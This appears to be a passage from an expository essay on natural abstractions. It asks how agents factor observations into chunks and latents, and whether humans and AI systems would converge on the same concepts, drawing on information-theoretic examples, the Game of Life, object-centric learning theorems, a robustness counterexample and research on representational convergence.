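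Rimon left the measure of usefulness undefined, and defining it is most of the difficulty. One candidate is the amount of information the chunks share. The valley's four outcomes can be written as a pair of yes-or-no coordinates in three ways. West and east share 0.531 bits, and the other two pairs, which both include agreement, share none. The search would therefore choose west and east, as most people would. Garrabrant's method excludes that pair because it looks for independent factors.

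However, shared information does not work as a general measure. If the search may put copies of the same fact in both chunks, two complete copies of the outcome get the highest score. If copies are not allowed and each combination of coordinate values must correspond to one outcome, every factorization of Dana's eight equally likely outcomes has independent coordinates, so every score is zero. A better measure would have to favour some facts over others for a reason outside the distribution, such as what an agent wants to do with them.

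### Building chunks from lower-level abstractions

The basic algorithm in Thane Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) resembles condensation. For every subset of the given variables, it finds the information that all the variables in it share, removes whatever a larger subset also shares, and deletes any latent left empty. The remaining latents form a hierarchy from the most widely shared information to the details of single variables.

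To deal with synergy, Ruthenis adds an initial step that computes a variable for the synergistic information in every subset of the original variables. For two independent bits, this variable is their xor. The algorithm then adds these new variables to the original ones and searches the enlarged collection for shared information.

This partly works on the record on which condensation failed. The algorithm finds a, but it also finds whether b and c differ and whether the number of heads is odd, which are the facts that the other two ways of pairing the digits reveal. It ranks none of the three above the others. Instead of choosing a grouping, it lists everything that any of the groupings would reveal.

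The proposal gives a more plausible account of dogs. Ruthenis treats an animal's DNA, skull shape and bark as synergistic with respect to the atoms, and "dog" as the information that these features share. The lower-level abstractions then serve as the chunks for the higher one. An observer must first know that the object is an ordinary animal, since a dog's head might belong to a statue, but after that any one feature is enough to identify a dog.

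Problems remain even with a suitable list of variables. Including the xor of two bits adds a third bit to a description that needed only two, so the hierarchy is not the shortest description of the data. Ten starting variables could produce an enlarged collection of 1,023 variables, which has about 9 × 10^307 subsets. Ruthenis accepts that any practical version would need shortcuts for choosing which groups to try.

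A commenter suggested a different definition, under which "dog" is the information shared by every set of atoms large enough to reveal a dog, even if the sets overlap. Ruthenis thought a version of this was more correct, provided that each higher-level latent had to contain something absent from the lower levels. This definition would not require calculating synergy separately, but it would still start with atoms, and Ruthenis calls assuming a suitable set of starting variables "a deceptively major problem".

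### Structures that move

The problem is clearest in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After forty steps it has moved ten cells diagonally and occupies none of its original cells.

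*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025) asks which variables the glider is an abstraction over. Any fixed set of cells contains the glider only for a while. Ruthenis tried defining it as a function of the whole grid but found that this soon became unwieldy. Many other things behave the same way. For example, when a television switches from a football match to a kitchen, the same pixels correspond to different parts of the world. Structure learning usually involves many samples from one fixed structure, but here the structure changes from sample to sample.

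Garrabrant's talk also uses the Game of Life, with one factor for the starting state of each cell. The history of any later cell is then a square of starting cells around it, which grows by one cell in every direction at each step. An audience member asked how anyone could know that the simulation had this factorization. Garrabrant replied that he had defined it, and that there was an "obnoxious number" of other factorizations. His framework describes how influence spreads between cells once someone has chosen the cells, and the glider raises the question of whether cells were the right choice.

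Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggested using some variables to decide which others to examine. Given the glider's position, a learner could read a small window of cells around it, and the window's contents would repeat every four steps. The window could then serve as a chunk that moves with the glider. But this is a recoding of the grid, and a learner must recognise the glider to place the window.

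Ruthenis suggests trying many transformations of the data until a familiar pattern appears, starting with those most likely in a world with simple abstractions. Image-recognition networks do something similar on a small scale when they apply the same detector at every position in a picture. The approach takes the raw variables and an existing library of abstractions as input and outputs a transformation that reveals a known pattern in the data. It assumes a probability distribution over the structures that the world is likely to contain, but Ruthenis has not specified that distribution in a form a computer could use.

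### Learning which pixels belong together

Object-centric learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with representing a picture as separate objects, has theorems of the required kind. *Interaction Asymmetry* (ICLR 2025) starts from the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. The learner receives unlabeled pictures, each assumed to be generated by an unknown function f from groups of latent variables, with one group per object.

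*Interaction Asymmetry* (2025) expresses the principle through the derivatives of f, with a number n for the complexity of the interactions allowed between objects:

- With n = 0, no pixel responds to small changes in two different objects.
- With n = 1, a pixel may respond to two objects, but their effects simply add, as when two lamps shine on the same spot.
- With n = 2, limited interactions are possible, such as an effect proportional to the product of one property from each object.

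*Interaction Asymmetry* assumes that latent variables interact with order at most n between objects and in more complex ways within an object. Under the paper's assumptions, the learner can separate each object's latent variables from those of other objects. *Interaction Asymmetry* proves this result up to n = 2, recovers earlier theorems about objects as the cases n = 0 and n = 1, and conjectures that the same strategy works for larger n.

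Two discs that do not overlap illustrate the case n = 0. A pixel on the edge of the first disc responds to that disc's size and position. If a learner wrongly puts the first disc's size in one group and its position in another, the edge pixel responds to both groups, which the condition forbids. Blending the sizes of the two discs also fails, because each blended variable alters pixels in both discs. The correct groups of latent variables also divide the pixels, since every pixel that responds to anything responds to only one object.

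This division can differ from picture to picture. When a disc moves, a different set of pixels responds to its position, so the theorem applies to moving objects, which a fixed set of chunks cannot handle. The theorem assumes that a smooth function with the right kind of interactions generated the pictures, which may be false for shadows, reflections and objects that hide one another.

The result depends more on the original pixels when n = 0 than when n = 1. Suppose a camera reported sums and differences of many pixels instead of the pixels themselves. Most readings would then respond to both discs, so the condition for n = 0 would fail. The condition for n = 1 would still hold, because effects that add in every pixel also add in any sum or difference of pixels. A learner that relies on the n = 1 condition therefore needs the right coordinates only up to a linear recoding. A nonlinear recoding,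 such as multiplying one pixel's brightness by another's, can still break the condition.

The theory also suggests a training method that penalises a network for using more latent capacity than it needs and for letting different objects interact when it reconstructs an image. On artificial images of several objects, a network trained this way separated the objects about as well as existing models with more explicit built-in assumptions about objects.

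## Whether humans and AI systems would use the same factorization

*Interaction Asymmetry* lets a learner find objects without supervision, but only from pixels that a camera has already recorded. A learner that used a different kind of sensor, or grouped the same readings differently, might learn different concepts.

### Two groupings of one record

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system. Both observe Dana's record of three fair coin flips, (a, b, a, c). Both give each of the eight possible strings probability 1/8, so they would agree on every bet about the record.

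Alice groups positions 1 and 2 against positions 3 and 4, so her chunks are (a, b) and (a, c), and her natural latent is a. Bob groups positions 1 and 3 against positions 2 and 4, so his chunks are (a, a) and (b, c). These are independent, which leaves no dependence for a latent to explain, so his natural latent is a constant. Conditioning on that constant leaves Alice's latent with one full bit of entropy, the maximum for a binary variable. Bob can still read a from his data, but no latent variable in his model represents it.

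The central theorem still holds in this case. If M is Bob's constant, and Y1 and Y2 are his chunks, the bound is

H(a|M) ≤ I(Y1; Y2 | M) + H(a|Y1) + H(a|Y2) = 0 + 0 + 1

The whole bit comes from the last term, because b and c carry no information about a. Alice's chunks do not appear in the calculation. Bob's latent therefore determines hers whenever each of his chunks does, even if they divide the data differently. If he had grouped positions 1 and 4 against positions 2 and 3, both his chunks would have contained a, and the translation would have worked.

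### Reasons to expect enough agreement

Humans and AI systems could independently start by dividing their observations by place and time, because the light that reaches an eye or a camera comes from a particular place at a particular time. This division is also useful for prediction. Erik and colleagues illustrate this with a cat chasing a mouse. The movements of single hairs in the cat's coat are of no use to the mouse, because noise soon washes out their effects, but the mouse can predict what follows from the cat's position and direction. Many other animals with different goals would also have reason to track the cat's position and direction.

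Locality doesn't determine where one region stops and the next begins, so the agents may still draw different boundaries. But their factorizations would then differ only by a regrouping, which rarely matters for a fact that is recorded in many places. Examples are *a* in the record with twenty copies of it, and the general properties of dogs in the large random sets that Wentworth and Lorell use as chunks.

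The agents also don't have to share every chunk. Suppose Alice divides her information about dogs into face, fur and bark, while Bob divides his into face, bark and genome. Alice's latent can be computed from either the face or the bark alone. Bob's three chunks are independent given his latent, so the face and the bark are too. The theorem, applied to those two chunks, then guarantees that his latent determines hers. The agents must make the same predictions about faces and barks, but may disagree about fur and genomes. Condensation has a similar requirement, since in Demski's account agents need only agree that certain variables exist.

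These arguments are weaker for systems whose inputs are not organized by spatial location. A magnetic resonance scanner records spatial frequencies, so each reading depends on a whole slice of the body. A language model reads text, where neighbouring words may describe distant places. Such a system could reconstruct a spatial division, but it would have to learn to do so. In *The Plan* (2025), a statement of research aims, Wentworth proposes to test the mathematics of abstraction on many ordinary physical systems. Those tests could show how often local chunks have good natural latents, but not whether a given AI system uses local chunks.

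### When each agent has its own view

So far Alice and Bob have both had access to all the data, but a person and an AI system often observe different things. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* describes them watching one room through cameras in opposite corners, each seeing only one feed. The two feeds divide the observables into what Alice sees and what Bob sees, so nobody has to negotiate a division. A concept they share is then one that each can work out from their own feed.

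Exact sharing is nearly impossible when two observers have different views of the same thing. If there is an elephant in the room, Alice's screen may show its front and Bob's its back, and any picture on her screen is compatible with many on his. In a reply under *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, the essay's author points out that only a constant is then guaranteed to be the same for both.

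Suppose the two agents' feeds are normally distributed with correlation r, and a latent variable explains all the dependence between them. Each agent's remainder is the information about the latent that the agent lacks and the other's feed would supply. The two remainders add up to at least log₂(1 + r) bits, so the larger is at least ½ log₂(1 + r) bits. One agent's remainder can be smaller than this, but then the other's must be larger. If Alice's own feed served as the latent, for example, she would lack nothing and Bob would lack a great deal. The best compromise gives both agents the same remainder.

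| Correlation between feeds | Information the feeds share (bits) | Remainder for each agent under the best compromise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 |

This remainder grows as the feeds become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical and either can serve as the latent. It is larger than everything the feeds share at a correlation of 0.5, but only a small part of a rich concept at 0.99.

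The agents can do better if they accept a latent that leaves some dependence unexplained. At a correlation of 0.8, the feeds share 0.74 bits. Leaving 0.05 bits of that unexplained cuts the remainder under the best compromise from 0.42 to 0.26.

According to the essay, an AI's version of a shared concept would contain something that people could not recover from their own observations, and people's version would contain something that the AI could not recover from its own. Whether that matters depends on the concept. An error of half a bit is harmless in an estimate of temperature, but it is a lot of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient consented.

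### Abstractions that depend on the observer

Locality may also be too weak to determine which facts an agent tracks. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, raised this with Wentworth in a recorded conversation. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept for people because they care about large-scale patterns in a gas, but that it would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

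Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still summarise what such a person could use. Because the motion of a gas is chaotic, tiny errors in measuring its earlier state grow until nothing else in the measurements helps predict any particle's later position. Soto objected that you can't work out where one particle is from the pressure. Wentworth answered that an observer can't freely choose what to track, since the available observations limit which states the observer can tell apart.

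On this view, the factorization depends on the observer's senses rather than the observer's goals. Soto concluded that someone with different sensory receptors might have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. Soto then asked about an AI system that had developed a goal involving some molecular pattern of no interest to people.

Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game whose winning conditions are revealed late, a good player gathers resources and learns many things that might prove useful. An agent shaped by such goals can learn a new abstraction when it needs one. People cannot see infrared light, for instance, but they can build thermal cameras and learn to think about what the cameras show. Wentworth expects the same of any AI system capable enough to be dangerous, so humans and such a system should each be able to learn almost any natural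 abstraction the other can use.

If he is right, people and machines could each adopt the other's chunks. But the theorem applies only to latent variables over chunks that the agents actually share, so a person trying to interpret a machine would still have to find out which chunks it was using.

Another argument for observer-dependence comes from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases from the motion of their molecules. The entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic states fit its large-scale description. Positions and speeds are continuous, so physicists make the count finite by dividing the possible states into small cells. Classical physics does not determine the size of these cells.

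The size of the cells matters little, because changing it leaves the differences in entropy between large-scale states the same. Each particle has three coordinates of position and three of momentum, so halving every side of a cell multiplies the number of cells by 64 for each particle, which adds six bits per particle to the entropy of every large-scale state. The choice of large-scale variables matters more, because someone who describes the gas by other quantities will group its microscopic states differently.

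The size of the *chunks* matters too. Suppose a gas of single atoms is at 300 kelvin, and someone estimates its temperature from the kinetic energy of the atoms in one chunk. With 100 atoms the typical error is about 24 kelvin, and with a million it is about a quarter of a kelvin. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air holds more than 10^16 molecules, which makes the error negligible. Agents whose chunks are at least a millimetre wide could therefore agree about temperature even if their chunks differed a thousandfold in width. Temperature would be a poor latent for an agent with chunks of a few hundred atoms.

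Instruments also filter what AI systems observe. Engineers design cameras for the wavelengths people see and microphones for the frequencies people hear, and people then choose what to photograph and write about. An AI system trained on such records receives data that people have already divided up to some extent. A system trained on protein folding or the distribution of galaxies might form concepts with no counterpart in photographs of streets and kitchens.

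### Too many latents to choose from

Two agents with the same observations could attend to different parts of them. Adragna, a reader of the theory, pointed out that any subset of a collection of dogs may have a natural latent of its own. The dogs with three legs and grey fur, for example, share everything that dogs in general share, plus a few more properties. A collection of 20 dogs has 1,048,555 subsets with at least two members. Adragna asked which of these latents we should expect an advanced AI system to learn.

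In another discussion, a reader made the complaint more general, arguing that agents end up with latents at every scale and that the theory does not identify the few that matter for communicating with an agent or interpreting it. A defender of natural latents replied that some latents cover much more of space and time than others. The common features of cats appear wherever there are cats, whereas the details of one cat's genome appear only in that cat's cells. The wider latent is therefore more likely to be relevant to any given agent, unless the agent has reason to expect to encounter that particular cat.

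The reader was not satisfied, because the features that all cats share may not be the ones that matter. A mouse, for example, needs to avoid the cat every time and has no use for most of what cats have in common. Two agents could at least measure a latent's extent in space and time separately and get similar answers. But this measure ranks latents by how widely they occur, and an agent's goals may favour a rare one.

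### When predictions agree only approximately

The translation theorem requires a person and a machine to agree exactly on the probability of every outcome, which they never will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) shows that near-agreement by a common measure is not enough.

In the counterexample, X1 is a message of a million random bits that someone sends through a channel, and X2 is the message that comes out. If the channel works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is a million random bits unrelated to X1. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and gives a probability of only 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, to it being broken. Bob is equally certain that it is broken.

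For Alice, the message itself is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit, which comes from the slight chance that X2 fails to reveal it. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. The two latents differ by a million bits, even though both are almost perfect.

Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, so about 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. Fifty is far less than a million, and the contrast can be made arbitrarily large. If the tiny probability is 2^−n and the message has 2^(n/2) bits, then as n grows, the divergence stays at about n bits and the errors shrink towards zero, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially.

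The translation argument requires Alice's latent to be redundant in Bob's model as well as in hers, and this condition fails. In Bob's model, the output reveals almost nothing about the message, so the redundancy error is nearly a million bits.

These agents may not approximately agree in any ordinary sense, since Alice gives a probability of almost 1 that the output will match the input and Bob gives almost 0. If they met a stricter standard, with their probabilities for every event differing by at most one percentage point, a standard bound on entropy would guarantee that the redundancy error of a yes-or-no latent is less than a tenth of a bit larger in Bob's model than in Alice's. For a latent of a million bits, the same disagreement could add about 10,000 bits of error. Simple concepts would therefore carry over from Alice's model to Bob's, but very detailed ones might not.

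*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers changing the measure, but notes that the divergence has convenient properties and connects the theory to thermodynamics. It suggests two other remedies. One assumes a single true distribution and has both agents look for latents that are natural under it. The other requires a particular latent, made by redrawing each chunk at random from its distribution given the other chunks. In the example, Alice's redrawn latent nearly always contains the message and Bob's is nearly always noise. But given any particular value of the latent, their expectations about the chunks differ by only about 100 bits on average. A July 2024 addition to the essay proves a general bound for latents of this kind. The bound gets worse as the number of chunks grows. The uniqueness theorem does not cover the redrawn latents because they contain noise.

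Several readers questioned whether the counterexample describes a fault. One wrote that a short scientific paper can decide between two theories of the brain, and that a few bits of evidence should then change a researcher's concepts drastically. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a latent and a probability for each of two incompatible hypotheses, rather than derive one latent from a mixture of them. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and disagree only about which one applied.

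Shared experience would also help. If the channel is either permanently working or permanently broken, observing a single transmission is enough to tell which, since a broken channel would reproduce the message by luck with a probability of only 2^−1,000,000. The danger is therefore greatest for things neither agent has observed yet.

This case matters for AI. One reader of the theorem imagined a person and an AI system that agree in their predictions about some future observations. The AI system makes the observations, and the person then works out what they want to know from the AI system's latent variables, without seeing the data. The reply was that the lack of robustness would be expected to cause trouble precisely when a system learns this much. The reader had also noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not even approximately determine, and that such things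 fail the redundancy condition from the start.

### Replacing probabilities with programs

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents the suggested repair, the version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, through a customer and a bartender who are both ideal predictors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The puzzle is why the bartender brings what the customer expected, even though they have had no chance to compare categories. If one sorted drinks by colour and the other by alcohol content, a customer who wanted something blue might get something pink.

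This version contains no probability distributions. The data are strings of binary digits, one for each drink, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The latent Λ is also a string, and each drink has a private string for its remaining details. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the private strings together are nearly the shortest description of all the drinks.
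- **Redundancy:** for each drink taken alone, Λ and some private string are nearly its shortest description.

Suppose three drinks share a recipe of 1,000 bits, and each has 5,000 random bits of its own. The shortest description of all three takes about 16,000 bits, and the shortest description of any one takes about 6,000. If Λ is the recipe, it meets both conditions, mediation and redundancy. If Λ were empty, each drink would need its own copy of the recipe and the total would rise to 18,000 bits, so mediation would fail. If Λ also contained the first drink's random bits, describing the second would take 11,000 bits instead of 6,000, so redundancy would fail.

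The theorem is that if Λ and Λ′ both satisfy the conditions, a short program computes either from the other. Its length is at most of the order of the errors plus the logarithm of the complexity of the data. Finding it may be impossible in practice, since no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general.

This removes the need for matching probabilities, but one reader doubted that it avoided the problem, because both agents now observe the same data points. The essay openly assumes that the customer and the bartender already divide the world into separate drinks and that both see all of them, which it calls "our most egregious simplification". The two also need the same background knowledge, at least where they use it to shorten their descriptions.

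The agents can derive the categories from the separate drinks by looking for a way to sort them so that each group has a natural latent and different groups share no information. With eight drinks, numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 might form one group, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information. Small differences in sorting matter little, because the proof can use any two drinks over which the latent is natural and ignore the others.

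A recoding that mixes the drinks has a much larger effect. Suppose the bartender stores the first drink in full and every later drink as its digit-by-digit difference from the one before. The original strings can still be rebuilt in order. But if each string is the recipe followed by private details, the recipe cancels out of every entry except the first. The entries then have nothing in common, and the natural latent over them is empty. Compressed video files store most of their frames in roughly this way, as changes from other frames, so an AI system trained directly on those files would start from data encoded like this.

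### Evidence that representations converge

Researchers have studied whether different networks learn the same representations, and Erik and colleagues described the results up to 2023 as mixed. Different image-recognition networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, but an early study of convergence found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a mathematical task and found that they learned different representations, and in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same sequence.

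Later results are more favourable. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. They measured how often two models represented the same items as most alike, and found that better language models matched vision models more closely. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

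In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They trained a translator from one model's lists to another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. In the best cases, the translated lists had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

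In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people represent objects. They asked models to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. From these answers they derived 66 dimensions along which the models compared objects. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret and resembled those behind human judgements. The dimensions also corresponded to activity patterns in human brain regions that respond to places, faces and bodies.

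*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI systems, concludes that networks reflect the structure of the world, and that this holds across models and types of data. Its examples include how language models represent numbers, days of the week and months.

All this is evidence of shared concepts, but most of it cannot show that the systems would have found the same factorization independently. Suppose researchers train two networks on Dana's record of three coins, (a, b, a, c), and both learn to represent a. Two networks trained on Eli's record, (b, a, b, c), would both learn to represent b. Each pair would converge perfectly, but the format of the record would determine what they converged on.

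The experiments with real systems have the same limitation to varying degrees. The text models that Jha and colleagues translated between were all trained on human writing. Du and colleagues supplied the objects, so people had already decided what counted as one object. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small detector at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Comparisons between animals have a similar limitation. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, but their eyes also all preserve the layout of the scene.

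Comparing models of pictures with models of captions is more informative, because a grid of pixels and a string of words have so little in common that a shared format cannot explain why the models agree. Shared data might still explain it, since the captions name the objects that people pick out in the pictures and so reflect how people divide the scene.

Researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, so shared training data cannot explain the overlap. But AlphaZero received each position as pieces on 64 squares, the same division that human players use, so the finding does not show whether it would have arrived at that division without being given it.

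A direct test would have to rule out both explanations. One could record the same events with two unrelated kinds of sensor, scramble one set of readings with an invertible function that mixes values from distant places, and train a separate network on each set without human labels or captions. If the networks learned matching concepts, they would have found a common division that nobody had given them.
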